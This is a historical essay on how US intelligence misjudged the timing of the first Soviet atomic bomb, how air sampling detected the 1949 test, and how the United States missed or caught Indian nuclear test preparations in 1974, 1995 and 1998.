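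By early 1947 four such scientists had defected, and Soviet officials stopped telling East Germans anything about their colleagues in Russia. Censors checked all the scientists' letters but let them write about the weather. In 1951 British analysts compared one group's remarks about the weather with charts of the whole Soviet Union for the same days. After about a dozen comparisons, only one stretch of the Urals matched. One of the Germans had also described a train journey, which helped the analysts place the group within 20 miles of the town of Kyshtym. The reactor that made the plutonium for the first Soviet bomb was in the same area, but the Soviets had tested that bomb two years earlier.

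Even if American intelligence had tracked all the Germans, it would have seen only part of the Soviet program. A later CIA study, summarized in Burr's *CIA Debriefed Soviet H-Bomb Eye-Witness in 1957* (2018), drew on interviews with scientists who had returned. It concluded that the Germans had greatly sped up the program, including the production of uranium metal, but had not worked directly on weapons.

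### The Bitterfeld calcium

Because the analysts knew about Riehl, they quickly saw the importance of the calcium from Bitterfeld. In December 1946 an engineer reported that the plant had started making 500 kilograms of calcium metal a day, but he wrongly believed that it served to slow down some atomic process. Lowenhaupt recalls in *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium* that his section recognized its real use because Riehl's old company had used calcium to strip the oxygen from uranium oxide and leave the metal. By mid-January 1947 the section had learned that the Soviets wanted 30 tons of calcium a month, and that the plant would have to distill it to make it pure enough.

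It takes two atoms of calcium to free one atom of uranium, and a uranium atom weighs about six times as much as a calcium atom, so 30 tons of calcium can yield at most about 89 tons of uranium. In practice, chemists add more calcium than the reaction needs, and some is lost, so the analysts estimated about 60 tons of uranium a month.

They then looked for an innocent explanation. Former Bitterfeld engineers told them that during the war the plant had made about 5 tons a month of 95 percent pure calcium, which manufacturers used to remove the last traces of gas from radio tubes. It had also made some 20 tons a month of calcium alloys for railway bearings. The quantity the Soviets wanted was therefore not hugely different from what German industry had once used. The purity was much stranger, because the Soviet specification allowed less than one part per million of boron, a limit that a maker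 of radio tubes would have had no reason to set. Boron and a few other elements absorb neutrons, so even minute amounts of them in the uranium can stop a reactor.

The Soviet order could also be compared with American calcium figures, but accounts of those differ. Steury gives total American production at the time as 3 to 5 tons a year. Lowenhaupt, on whose articles Steury relied, gives that figure for non-atomic uses only, and adds that Union Carbide, one of the two American producers, was selling most of its calcium to the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear program. Total production must therefore have been higher than Steury's figure. The figure for non-atomic uses is more useful here, because the analysts wanted to know how much calcium an industrial country would use if it were not making uranium. The Soviet order was at least 70 times that amount.

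On 1 June 1947 the analysts wrote that the Soviets appeared to be building two plutonium reactors with a total power of 500 megawatts. They seem to have had in mind the American reactors at Hanford, which ran at about 250 megawatts each. In a later estimate they assumed that two such reactors would need 200 tons of uranium to start and about 500 tons a year after that. This comes to 700 tons in the first year, and Bitterfeld's calcium would have been enough for 720 tons.

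The evidence that arrived after June supported them. A source with access to the plant's records provided a document showing that three rail cars of calcium had left for Elektrostal on 26 July. Another engineer sold his research papers and handed over samples. By late 1947 an American laboratory had found the distilled calcium pure enough for reactors.

Some officers were so sure of the calcium's purpose that they planned to sabotage it. In the spring of 1948 Eric Welsh, the head of British atomic intelligence, suggested that his agent at Bitterfeld add a little boron to it. Welsh, who had once been a chemist at the plant, worried that routine tests would detect the boron. An American colleague remembered that the Manhattan Project had made boron enriched in boron-10, the isotope that absorbs neutrons. A much smaller amount of this would be enough to spoil the calcium. The Atomic Energy Commission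 lent them some without paperwork. Then the plant stopped distilling calcium for a year, and the agent grew afraid and refused to add enough. The plan was still pending when the Soviets tested their bomb.

### Why the ore figure prevailed

In the same June 1947 report, the analysts concluded that the two reactors were beyond Soviet means. They estimated that the Soviet Union had 514 tons of uranium oxide in hand and 2,200 tons of uranium still in the ground. The oxide would have made about 440 tons of metal, too little for the reactors' first year, and the whole supply would have lasted about five years. The analysts also wrote that the program was reportedly going badly and that the Soviets seemed to have made too little metal for anything more than a very small pilot reactor.

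This was *bottleneck reasoning*, inferring how fast a program can go from the supply of one input thought to be scarce. The analysts' figures for calcium and ore did not agree, and they had much better evidence for the calcium figure. They could have concluded that Soviet planners, who knew how much uranium they could get, were ordering calcium to match. Lowenhaupt admits that this did not occur to anyone in his section at the time, and he blames hubris.

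The ore figure came from geological surveys made before the war. The United States and Britain had bought up most of the known high-grade ore, which was at least half uranium, while Soviet ore often contained only 1 or 2 percent. Pavel Sudoplatov, a wartime Soviet intelligence officer, later suggested that the Soviets had deceived the Americans about the ore. Steury disagrees, arguing that the old surveys looked like solid scientific data and were enough to mislead the Americans. By 1946 the Soviets were mining usable deposits in the Urals, but Western analysts had no direct evidence of them.

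The surveys could not have shown how much effort the Soviet government would put into poor ore. Low-grade deposits look worthless to a country that can buy better ore, but Stalin was prepared to use a huge workforce to find and mine them.

The assumed shortage of uranium ore does not explain the late forecast well, although historians often treat it as the main cause. It does explain why the analysts would not believe in two large reactors, but a shortage would have limited how many bombs the Soviets could make much more than it affected when they could make the first. In mid-1949 the analysts assumed that each ton of uranium would yield 200 to 400 grams of plutonium. At that rate, 8 kilograms, the amount that inspectors now treat as significant, would take 20 to 40 tons of uranium. In 1947 the analysts had already credited the Soviets with more than ten times that much. Running a reactor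 takes more than 20 to 40 tons, about 100 for one of the Hanford type, but the Soviets had that too.

The analysts' revisions fit this reading. In July 1948 Hillenkoetter told Truman that the Soviets had more uranium than his analysts had thought. He therefore raised the estimate of how many bombs they could produce, to a maximum of 50 by 1955, but left mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first one. A year later the evidence from calcium and the evidence from ore nearly agreed. The Soviets had enough distilled calcium to make 1,500 tons of uranium, and the analysts thought they had enough ore for 850 tons and possibly 1,320. The analysts still considered mid-1953 the most probable date for the first bomb.

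### The American timetable

Analysts based their dates for a Soviet bomb mostly on American experience. In June 1947 they assumed, as the worst case, that the Soviets were about to reach the stage the Americans had reached in December 1942, when they first ran a small reactor, and would then move as fast as the Americans had. The Americans tested their first bomb 31 months after running that reactor. Adding 31 months to June 1947 gives January 1950, the earliest date the analysts gave for a Soviet bomb.

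In hindsight, the American timeline fit the Soviet program remarkably well, although Steury writes that it was not a valid guide. The first Soviet reactor started up in Moscow on 25 December 1946, and the first Soviet test came 32 months later. Had the analysts known about the reactor, the same calculation would have given them July 1949. Their worst-case date was wrong because they started counting from the wrong month. The close match was partly luck, because stolen designs sped up the Soviet program and poor ore slowed it down, and there was no reason to expect the two effects to balance.

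American analysts had a clue that the first Soviet reactor had started earlier than they thought. In November 1946 the Soviets sent Bitterfeld a purity specification for calcium based only on how strongly each impurity should absorb neutrons in theory. In February 1947 they replaced it with a much more realistic one. Lowenhaupt learned years later that the Soviets had run a reactor by then. His section noticed the change in 1947 but attributed it to experiments with a small model that could not sustain a chain reaction. The analysts continued to believe that the first reactor had started in the middle or at the end of 1947, which would lead to a bomb in mid-1950 if the Soviets matched the American pace. A complete record of the calcium shipments could not have corrected the start date, because it showed only how large the program was.

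The much larger error was the jump from mid-1950 to mid-1953. Lowenhaupt writes that the Army engineers who ran his section worked out the minimum time a job would take and then judged the likely delay. For the Soviet bomb they evidently allowed three years of delay. They had some reason to, because they thought the Soviets were short of ore, and Hillenkoetter told Truman that in the summer of 1947 "the highest Soviet authority" had been seriously disturbed by the lack of progress. But Stalin was impatient, and an impatient leader can be unhappy with a program that is doing quite well.

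The analysts also counted on export controls. In March 1948 they judged that Soviet atomic plants were running close to capacity because they could not get enough laboratory equipment. The controls began as an American list, to which officials added vacuum pumps in April 1946. Steury writes that the controls operated from that month under COCOM, the Western committee that restricted exports to the Communist countries, and Lowenhaupt also calls the list "COCOM", in quotation marks, but Western governments did not set up the committee until 1949. The American controls had gaps. In 1947 Bitterfeld was still ordering vacuum pumps from a firm in the American zone of Germany, until the American command stopped the shipments in the middle of the year.

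Between late 1946 and 1948, a small group at Amtorg, the Soviet trading company in New York, also bought about $3 million worth of goods that seem to have been for the atomic program, including the machinery for a complete plant to extract radium from uranium waste. One member tried to buy the helium leak detectors that American uranium plants used. The group's leader, Sidenko, had previously run the atomic program's office in Berlin, but the Americans had his name as "Cedenko", from an intercepted letter, until a Soviet supply officer who defected in 1950 gave them the correct spelling. Lowenhaupt doubts that the controls slowed the program much, if at all.

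American habits also misled the analysts in smaller ways. They spent what Lowenhaupt calls far too much effort on the possibility that the Soviets would switch from calcium to magnesium, as the Americans had. They also misread the type of reactor. A reactor that makes plutonium from natural uranium needs graphite or heavy water to slow its neutrons, and a heavy-water reactor can tolerate less pure uranium. The very strict Soviet specification was therefore evidence of a graphite reactor. But nobody drew that conclusion, because the Americans used the same pure uranium in both kinds of reactor and assumed that the Soviets might do likewise. This mirror-imaging about a chemical specification is harder to notice than mirror-imaging about a leader's intentions, because the analysts were experts on the subject.

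### The warning of July 1949

The mistake about graphite mattered by the summer of 1949. R. Gordon Arneson, who handled atomic matters at the State Department, wrote in a covering note for that July's estimate that reliable intelligence had for the first time confirmed what had been educated guesses. This included definite proof of a large Soviet program to produce heavy water. He reasoned that if the Soviets meant to rely on heavy water alone, they could not make enough plutonium for a bomb before mid-1951. He had not heard even low-grade rumors of Soviet graphite, though he did not rule it out.

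The heavy water program was real, but a different program produced the bomb. According to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*, Kurchatov had told Stalin in 1946 that he would use graphite because it was quicker. The Americans had found the slower of two routes and were using it to set a limit on the whole program.

Arneson's second, better piece of news was evidence that the Soviets had completed what looked like a chemical plant for extracting plutonium. Such a plant is of no use until a reactor has been running for some time, so the evidence should have suggested that the program was at a late stage. The analysts cited it in support of mid-1950 as the earliest date for a Soviet bomb, but they did not bring the most probable date forward. Arneson cautioned that they might have misread the evidence, or that the Soviets might have built the plant before they had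 anything to put through it, as the Americans had done during the war. Both reasons for caution were sensible, but the bomb the Soviets tested two months later used plutonium.

### Spies, secret sources and priorities

ORE did not believe that the Soviets had gained anything from spying on the Manhattan Project, and the CIA still held this view in July 1950, several months after the British arrested Klaus Fuchs. The analysts therefore left out one of the Soviet program's biggest advantages, but the omission explains only part of their error. Burr (2009), who edits declassified nuclear documents at the National Security Archive, estimates that espionage saved the Soviets a year or two. Without it, the test would have come between August 1950 and August 1951, still well before mid-1953. If espionage saved several years, as Haynes and Klehr estimate, it would account for more of the error.

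The Soviets also benefited from public information. The US government published an official history of the Manhattan Project in 1945, and every Soviet physicist knew after Hiroshima that a bomb would work. Many American officials believed that the Soviets had started only after the war. RAND Corporation researchers Melville Ruggles and Arnold Kramish later found that this was wrong, and Time's *Russian Manhattan Project* reported that most of the researchers' information came from surprisingly open sources. But knowing about the early start should not have changed the forecast much, since Kurchatov had only about 100 people in early 1944.

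Steury suggests another explanation, that the analysts were scientists who liked hard data and may have been unused to relying on secret sources. Willard Machle, the CIA's head of scientific intelligence, made a related complaint on 29 September 1949 about an "almost total failure of conventional intelligence", by which he meant estimates of uranium supply that rested entirely on prewar geology. Machle was right about the ore, but Lowenhaupt's account does not fit the idea that his colleagues distrusted secret reports. They interviewed some of the Bitterfeld engineers twice, took the calcium figures to Union Carbide for checking, and compared the sources' descriptions with aerial photographs from 1943. He says they fed the results into the estimates of 1948 and 1949 as fast as they could compile them. He was defending his own section, although he is hard on it elsewhere. But the analysts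 did not let good evidence about calcium overturn a weaker assumption about ore.

The CIA may also have paid too little attention to the Soviet bomb. Its Office of Reports and Estimates wrote about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949, and none was devoted to the subject. Its analysts were busy with the Berlin blockade and the risk of a Communist victory in the Italian elections, and they generally thought the Soviet Union was unlikely to attack the West. A committee that investigated the CIA in early 1949 had already criticized the lack of coordination in its scientific intelligence. But the count makes the neglect look worse than it was, because specialists were writing separate reports on the Soviet program every six months for Congress and the military.

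More attention might not have produced a better date. The specialists gave the subject their full attention, yet between June and December 1947 they moved their earliest date from January 1950 to 1951. Low priority better explains why nobody outside their small circle made them defend the three years they had added for Soviet delays. It also explains an embarrassment after the test. Burr notes that ORE issued a paper on 20 September 1949 that again gave mid-1953 as the most probable date, although Air Force planes had already collected dust from the explosion.

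### Hillenkoetter's defense

On 17 October 1949 Hillenkoetter told the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that the CIA had made an "error of a few months" and that he did not think it had been taken by surprise. Five days earlier, General Omar Bradley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had similarly told a public audience in Ohio that the explosion had come several months before the Joint Chiefs' earliest estimates, according to the New Zealand Press Association's *U.S. DEFENCE AGAINST ATOMIC ATTACK*.

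Both men were measuring from the earliest possible date. The committee's chairman, Senator Brien McMahon, read out the other date, mid-1953, and Senator Eugene Millikin called it a "very bad mis-estimate". Representative Chet Holifield defended Hillenkoetter, saying that one could not order intelligence out of Russia like groceries.

Hillenkoetter had a point, because the earliest date mattered to the people who used the estimates. Arneson had explained in July that military planners wanted to be on the safe side, so the estimates assumed the Soviets would solve their remaining problems reasonably fast. A planner who prepared for mid-1950 would have been ten months late rather than four years. But in July 1948 Hillenkoetter had told the president that a bomb by mid-1950 was only remotely possible, so he could hardly claim afterward that this had been his forecast. Mid-1950 also failed as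 an earliest possible date, because the Soviets had the bomb before then.

Senator Edwin Johnson of the committee also asked how the Soviets could have stumbled on the best method without some help, and Hillenkoetter credited the high quality of Soviet science. Walter Bedell Smith replaced Hillenkoetter in October 1950 and broke up ORE the following month. ORE's critics had put its forecast of the Soviet bomb at the top of their complaints.

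## How the first Soviet test was detected from the air, September 1949

Five days after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska passed through dust from the explosion. It was carrying filter papers to catch such dust. The Air Force had been flying these filters routinely since the spring, even though American analysts did not expect a Soviet bomb for years.

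### Why the Air Force was already looking

In September 1946 General Hoyt Vandenberg, who then ran the CIA's small predecessor, wrote to the head of the Manhattan Project about monitoring the atmosphere for foreign nuclear tests. The Manhattan Project replied that the idea was practicable but the instruments and procedures needed work, according to an account Doyle Northrup and Rock published in the CIA's journal twenty years later. Northrup had been technical director of the Air Force's detection office. In March 1947 Vandenberg asked the armed services and the Atomic Energy Commission to help plan a system.

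Lewis Strauss, an investment banker who had just joined the Commission, usually gets the credit, though he did not originate the idea. He asked what the military was doing to detect a Soviet test and learned it was doing nothing. James Forrestal, the Navy secretary, refused to believe this until he had made a few phone calls. According to Invention & Technology's *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb*, Strauss warned him that if the services would not do the job, the Commission would have to ask Congress for money to buy planes, and Congress would then find out that nobody had been watching. In September 1947 Dwight Eisenhower, the Army's chief of staff, made the Army Air Forces responsible for detecting atomic explosions anywhere in the world. Strauss's threat probably helped turn a committee's plan into this order. The Air Force became a separate service two days after the order and kept the assignment.

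Burr relates that officials such as Strauss wanted to avoid an "atomic Pearl Harbor". This argument did not depend on any forecast, because without monitoring the United States could miss a Soviet test in 1948 or in 1958. Forecasts at the time did not help Strauss's case. According to Friedman, Lockhart and Blifford in *Detecting the Soviet Bomb*, Robert Oppenheimer and General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, still thought the Soviets were a decade from success.

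Oppenheimer also doubted that detection would work. Scientists had found fallout from American tests thousands of miles away, but they had known when to look. He thought a bomb exploded high in the air would leave particles too few and too small to catch, and in December 1947 a panel he chaired expressed "grave doubts" about the whole undertaking. In March 1948 Frederick Henriques, chief scientist of Tracerlab, a small Boston company, calculated that the vaporized bomb would condense into larger particles as it cooled.

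The Air Force tried the methods a few weeks later, during a series of American tests in the Pacific called Sandstone. Aircraft collected usable debris as far away as the Azores, according to *To Catch a Bug* (Gordin, 2009). Seismometers more than 500 miles away could not detect even the largest explosion, equivalent to 49,000 tons of TNT, and sound detectors could not pick it up beyond 1,700 miles.

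The detection office asked for $30 million for the next year's research and got $6 million. By the spring of 1949 it had an interim network, the first working part of what the Air Force called the Atomic Energy Detection System. The network relied mostly on weather planes that were already flying over the North Pacific and the Arctic, so the flights didn't depend on anyone believing that a test was near.

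The office's budget was less secure than the flights. In mid-September 1949, while Tracerlab was analyzing the Soviet debris, a Defense Department research board ordered the office to stop spending. A panel had recommended a budget $1.7 million smaller than what the office had already committed. The board's chairman reversed the order after hearing what the office was working on. His advisers had long argued that the money would do more good in other fields, and that argument may have been easier to win because no test was expected.

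### Alert 112

The crews changed the filters every three hours, which meant depressurizing part of the plane in extreme cold. Nobody had told them what the filters were for. When a plane landed, technicians measured the filter papers with a Geiger counter, and a reading above a set level triggered an alert. The analysts had attributed the 111 alerts before September to natural causes such as volcanic eruptions. Some other misleading readings came from a few planes that had picked up contamination while flying close to the American tests.

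On 3 September a filter exposed at 18,000 feet gave 85 counts a minute, which set off alert 112. Gordin points out that this reading would not have set off an alert before 1 August, when the Air Force lowered the alert level from 100 counts to 50. The change probably made little difference, because a second filter from the same flight gave 153, enough for an alert under the old rule.

The second filter took three days to reach Tracerlab's laboratory in Berkeley, California. Meanwhile, technicians in Alaska kept measuring the first one, and staff in Washington plotted how fast its radioactivity was fading. They became increasingly convinced that the filter held material from recently split atoms. A chart on the wall, left over from Friday's intelligence briefing, gave 1953 as the most likely year for a Soviet test.

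The staff sent out more planes over the Labor Day weekend to learn whether the first one had met the front or the back of a radioactive cloud. On Monday a flight from Guam brought back a filter that measured 1,000 counts a minute. By 16 September the Air Force had flown 92 special flights, between Guam and the North Pole and from California to the British Isles, and collected more than 500 radioactive samples.

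Tracerlab telephoned at 3:30 in the morning on 7 September to say that it had found barium and cerium. It called again before nine to add molybdenum. All three are common products of splitting atoms. Two days later the CIA's director, Hillenkoetter (1949), was still cautious. His *Report of Surveillance* listed four possible causes, alone or in combination: an atomic explosion in Asia, a volcano, gases from the American plutonium plant at Hanford, and waste or an accident at a Soviet plant. A volcano in the northern Japanese islands had erupted on 2 September.

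By then the cloud had crossed North America and was over the Atlantic. On 10 September the Americans told the British that it was about to pass north of Scotland. Britain's next scheduled sampling flight was not due until 14 September, which might have been too late, so it sent up special flights. These collected up to 20 times as much radioactivity as British filters had caught from any of the Sandstone tests. At the time, British officials were also investigating allegations that Klaus Fuchs was a spy.

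The US Navy had a cheaper method. Its scientists had noticed that radiation counts on a laboratory roof rose when it rained, because rain washes dust out of the air. They put up clean aluminum roofs in Washington and on Kodiak Island, Alaska, collected the rainwater in tanks, and added aluminum sulphate to make the dust settle. The Navy had asked for $80,000 to expand this into a network, while the Air Force wanted $32 million for its planes. The Navy's method depended on the weather, as critics had objected, and it rained in both places at the right time. The Navy's chemists set aside a filter the Air Force had sent them because it gave only a few counts a minute, and the Kodiak samples were far more radioactive.

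### How the debris identified a bomb

When a uranium or plutonium atom splits, it leaves two lighter atoms, often radioactive ones such as barium-140 and molybdenum-99. Half of any barium-140 decays in about 13 days, and half of any molybdenum-99 in less than three, so any found in the air in quantity must have formed recently. A volcano can release natural radioactive material from the ground, but not these substances, so Tracerlab's results ruled out the eruption in Japan as the source.

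Chemists also used the different rates of decay to date the explosion. When atoms split, they produce molybdenum-99 and barium-140 in known proportions. Because the molybdenum decays faster, the ratio of molybdenum to barium halves about every three and a half days. If a chemist finds a quarter of the original ratio, the atoms split about a week earlier.

Chemists can tell a bomb from a reactor accident by repeating the calculation with other pairs of substances. In a bomb all the atoms split in an instant, so every pair gives the same date. The dates disagree for a reactor because atoms split continuously for weeks or months, and the short-lived products decay while the longer-lived ones accumulate. Tracerlab's dates agreed, which pointed to a bomb.

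The mixture of fission products also depends on which material split. Plutonium yields several times as much ruthenium-106 as uranium-235 does, and the laboratories identified ruthenium in the debris. They also found neptunium-239, which forms when ordinary uranium-238 absorbs a neutron. Tracerlab had never calibrated its measurements for neptunium, so Los Alamos irradiated some material over the weekend of 10 September to give it a sample for comparison. The Air Force's detection office concluded that the Soviets had exploded a plutonium core inside a shell of ordinary uranium, much like the first American test bomb and the one dropped on Nagasaki.

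Navy chemists later obtained more direct proof when they extracted a trace of plutonium from the Kodiak rainwater, enough to give off about ten alpha particles a minute. The tracks these particles left in photographic emulsion were the right length for plutonium. A chemist at the University of California then found that the mix of plutonium isotopes pointed to an explosion rather than a reactor accident.

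*Invention & Technology* goes further and treats the resemblance to the Nagasaki bomb as proof of massive Soviet espionage. The conclusion was correct, but the debris could not prove it, because Soviet physicists working alone might also have surrounded a plutonium core with uranium.

### Where and when

Meteorologists traced the cloud back along the winds to find its source. They had no reliable wind measurements over the Soviet Union for the first few days, so they calculated the winds from differences in air pressure and the earth's rotation. Gordin says these calculations could be wrong by 25 percent in either direction. The search area ran from 35 to 170 degrees east, from just west of Moscow to the far northeast of Siberia.

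Estimates of the date were better. The Navy thought the explosion was probably no earlier than 24 August. Vandenberg, by now the Air Force's chief of staff, reported on 22 September that it had happened between 26 and 29 August. Gordin writes that American officials settled on 27 August and believed it until the mid-1950s, while *Invention & Technology* says Tracerlab named a time on 29 August that was only an hour off. If so, Tracerlab's customers evidently did not rely on its figure. Analysts had found nothing in the acoustic records in September, but when they looked again they noticed weak signals at two stations. They used these to pinpoint the explosion at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan and to estimate its yield at about 20,000 tons of TNT.

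### From the laboratory to the White House

John Manley, a senior scientist at the Atomic Energy Commission, later wrote that by 14 September, 95 percent of the experts working on the data were convinced that the debris came from a bomb. Three years of reports on calcium and uranium ore had never produced such agreement. But the test had taken place more than two weeks earlier, and the experts could not tell from the debris what the Soviets would do next. If the planes had missed the cloud, the next chance would have been the second Soviet test, in September 1951.

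Vandenberg asked a panel under Vannevar Bush, the head of wartime research, to check the findings. The panel included Oppenheimer, who had once called the program nonsense. It endorsed the findings on 20 September, the same day the CIA's estimates office issued its paper repeating the forecast of mid-1953. Burr blames the office's detachment from scientific intelligence. Secrecy may also have contributed. Hillenkoetter had restricted his memorandum of 9 September to a very small circle, so the office's analysts may not have known.

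President Truman announced the explosion on 23 September. Burr (2019), in *National Security Archive Publishes New Documents on the First Soviet Nuclear Test*, writes that the White House wanted to announce it before the Soviets could boast about it. Northrup and Rock describe a more hurried decision. Officials were meeting that day to settle the text and timing of the announcement, and someone had proposed waiting a few days for further analysis, when they learned by telephone that a rumor of the test had reached the news wires. Truman (1949), in *Statement by President Truman in Response to First Soviet Nuclear Test*, spoke of "an atomic explosion" within recent weeks but did not reveal how he knew.

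### What followed

The announcement seems to have astonished the Soviet leaders, who did not know that the Americans could detect a test. They had kept theirs secret to avoid giving the United States a reason to speed up its own weapons work. Their reply did not admit to a test and implied that they had possessed the bomb since 1947. The Navy had some evidence against an early test. Its chemists had sampled ponds in Alaska in July 1948, found no fission products, and concluded that the Soviets had not exploded a bomb in the air in the past several years. But this could not rule out an untested bomb, and failing to detect a test is generally weaker evidence than detecting one, since the radioactive cloud can miss every sampling plane.

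The Americans did speed up early in 1950, when Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb. In April an interagency report, NSC 68, called for massive military spending. The Soviet bomb was one cause, and the victory of Mao's forces in the Chinese civil war in the same months was another. Burr thinks the bomb also made Stalin bolder and more willing to approve North Korea's invasion of the South.

Knowing that the Soviets had tested a bomb did not make it much easier to judge how many they had. In October 1949 Air Force intelligence judged that they could deliver atomic weapons against the northwestern United States, but they had only a handful of usable bombs even at the end of 1951.

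The United States kept its method secret for years, with some lapses. In late 1949 Senator Edwin Johnson let slip on television that the Soviet bomb contained plutonium, which implied that the Americans had samples of it, and Truman reprimanded him. The Soviets learned the method from spies at the British embassy, according to Burr, but the knowledge was of limited use to them while they kept testing in the open air. American physicists worked out from the debris of a Soviet test in August 1953 that the device was made of alternating layers of uranium and lithium deuteride, a fuel for hydrogen bombs. Aircraft became much less useful only after the test ban treaty of 1963, when both countries moved their tests underground.

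## India's nuclear tests: missed in 1974, caught in 1995, missed in 1998

Air sampling detects a nuclear test only after it has happened. The United States hoped to talk India out of testing, so it needed to know beforehand.

U.S. intelligence knew years before the 1974 test that India could probably build a bomb. *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb* (Richelson, 2006) reproduces a CIA study of the Indian nuclear program from February 1958, and in 1964 the Indian government announced its plutonium extraction plant in a press release. *Learning to Think the Unthinkable* (Fair, 2005) quotes a 1966 cable in which Washington told its embassy in New Delhi that India could probably have a device ready to test within a year of deciding to make one. The Americans did not know whether a prime minister would order a test, or when the scientists would be ready to carry it out.

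Such an order can be very hard to detect. In late 1982 or early 1983, two senior scientists asked Prime Minister Indira Gandhi for permission to test. She tentatively agreed, then changed her mind within 24 hours. Only a few Indian officials knew about it, and Fair found no evidence that the Americans did.

### The test of May 1974

In early 1972 secret sources told American intelligence that an Indian test was imminent. Analysts at the State Department's intelligence bureau wrote in a note of 14 January that India could test at an underground site, such as an abandoned mine, which would be hard to find. They added that a concerted Indian effort to hide the preparations "may well succeed", because the United States had given only modest priority to collecting intelligence on the subject. More than two years later, in 1974, the United States failed to detect India's test in advance.

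In August an interagency estimate put the chances that India would decide to test at "roughly even". Burr, in *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974*, cites the historian George Perkovich, who thinks Indian scientists had begun serious work on the components that spring and that Gandhi approved the final preparations in September. Reviewers later complained that the estimate was noncommittal and that the evidence had justified odds of 60 to 40 in favor of a test. They may have been right, but a president who ignored even odds seems very unlikely to have acted on 60 percent.

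Two individuals did better than the estimate. In June 1972 Ryohei Murata, a Japanese diplomat, told the State Department that India had decided to test and would do so in the Thar Desert in Rajasthan. He was right about the place and nearly right about the decision, but American officials discounted his warning when they learned that it was not his ministry's official view. In April 1973 John Pinajian, who represented the US Atomic Energy Commission in India, told the American consul in Bombay that he could not get access to key people and facilities, and that India might well have decided to test. One of those facilities was the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, whose director, Raja Ramanna, was helping to lead the work on the device. A month later Pinajian got some access to the center and noticed that the staff who did experimental work were missing. Like Flerov with the missing physics papers,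 he knew what should have been there. The consul passed on Pinajian's suspicions but called them "subjective and impressionistic", and the intelligence agencies did not follow them up.

In January 1974 the embassy in New Delhi reported that India's economic troubles had made an early test less likely than in previous years. On 18 May India exploded a device under the desert at Pokhran, in Rajasthan, and called the test peaceful.

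The official post-mortem, the Intelligence Community Staff's *An Examination of the Intelligence Community's Performance Before the Indian Nuclear Test* (1974), put most of the blame on low priority and poor communication. Analysts had written less and less about the Indian program during the 20 months before the test, and the reviewers found no sense of urgency, which they thought might have reflected the attitude of policymakers. That is plausible, since an interagency study of how to avert an Indian test had reached Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, in September 1972 and then sat on his desk. Analysts and intelligence collectors also communicated badly with each other, and each office tended to assume that another was looking for hard evidence of India's intentions.

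The reviewers also found that analysts had asked for satellite photographs and then failed to ask the government's photographic interpreters to study them. The details remain classified, but Burr infers that satellites had photographed the Thar Desert and that nobody examined the pictures for signs of a test. The reviewers recommended giving intelligence on the spread of nuclear weapons a much higher priority. Another internal review, in October 1976, found that their recommendations had had little effect.

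### What the satellites saw in 1995

The 1974 device had not given India a reliable weapon, and India's nuclear scientists wanted to test again. By 1995 they had reason to hurry, because diplomats in Geneva were negotiating a worldwide ban on nuclear tests. Prime Minister Narasimha Rao faced an election and pressure from the Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), and that November he let the scientists start preparing a test at Pokhran.

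American satellites photographed the preparations. Burr (2013) published some of the e-mails in which American arms control officials discussed the pictures from day to day. They were watching at least two places at the site. One had cables of the kind that engineers run down a shaft to measure an explosion. The cables kept changing shape in the pictures, with one thick cable on one day and two thinner ones the next. Another place had many trucks and people, and a vehicle with what looked like a satellite dish. The ITAIN Division's *India Update 19951215* (1995), an e-mail of 15 December, called the situation "clear as mud". The cables looked different again, perhaps only because the satellite had photographed them from another angle.

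The successful warning in 1995 relied on ambiguous photographs that several people looked at every day. The pictures showed preparations for a test but not whether Rao had decided to hold one, and American officials doubted that he had.

The State Department ordered a formal diplomatic protest anyway, on 10 December. Within days the American ambassador, Frank Wisner, showed Rao's principal secretary, A. N. Varma, a satellite photograph of the site and warned that a test would backfire on India. President Clinton telephoned Rao, who told him that India would act responsibly. The State Department wanted to keep the protest quiet because it thought Rao would find it harder to back down in public. But on 15 December The New York Times reported that the United States suspected India of preparing a test, after a reporter followed up a tip from an expert outside the government. Indian newspapers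 urged Rao to resist. His foreign minister then denied that India had ever planned a test, and the Americans took this to mean that Rao had decided against one.

It is unclear whether the démarche stopped the test. Admiral David Jeremiah, who led the official review of the 1998 failure, thought it probably had, according to the CIA's transcript of his press conference (1998). But in January 1996 the State Department's intelligence bureau wrote that it would be "vintage Rao" to let the scientists prepare for a test without authorizing them to conduct it, and Burr thinks this is what happened.

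The Indian editor Shekhar Gupta, who often talked to Rao after Rao left office, suggests in ThePrint's *Pokhran anniversary* that Rao never meant to test and wanted the Americans to catch him preparing. On his theory, they would relax once Rao seemed to give in, and his scientists would gain the 18 months to two years they still needed to get a hydrogen bomb ready. Gupta admits that his evidence is circumstantial. Rao would say only that the decision had been his own and that the rest would go with him to his funeral pyre. The State Department's explanation accounts for the same events without assuming that Rao arranged for the Americans to find out. On either account, the satellites had detected real preparations for a test that might never have taken place.

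### A site that was always nearly ready

The BJP's leader, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, became prime minister in May 1996 and lasted less than two weeks. One of his first acts was to authorize nuclear tests, but he suspended the order until parliament held a confidence vote, which he lost. American intelligence noticed more activity at Pokhran that spring, and the Clinton administration again urged India not to test. But American intelligence did not detect that scientists had put at least one nuclear device into a shaft, which was the most alarming step. Fair takes this detail from Perkovich's research.

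In August Vajpayee, now out of office, asked Wisner what would happen if India started underground tests. The embassy reported that he and his party would favor testing and that American arguments would not change their minds. In October 1997 the scientists had devices ready again, but another prime minister, I. K. Gujral, refused to let them test.

These episodes made it harder to warn of the next one. A State Department official told Fair that many people in Washington knew the site had been in a high state of readiness since 1995 or earlier, so trucks and cables there no longer meant much. And each time India had moved toward a test, it had not gone through with it. Specialists at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory in California also doubted that India would test, because they considered its capability inadequate and thought its scientists feared that a failed test would set the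 program back. Burr believes that this view was influential and contributed to the surprise of 1998. It was wrong about the scientists, who had been asking for permission to test since the early 1980s.

### From the manifesto to the tests

In its manifesto for the elections of February and March 1998, the BJP promised to "exercise the option to induct nuclear weapons". Vajpayee took office at the head of a coalition on 19 March. He met one of the country's leading weapons scientists a few days before taking office and another the day after. According to Fair, he approved the tests on condition that his government survived a confidence vote on 28 March, which it narrowly did.

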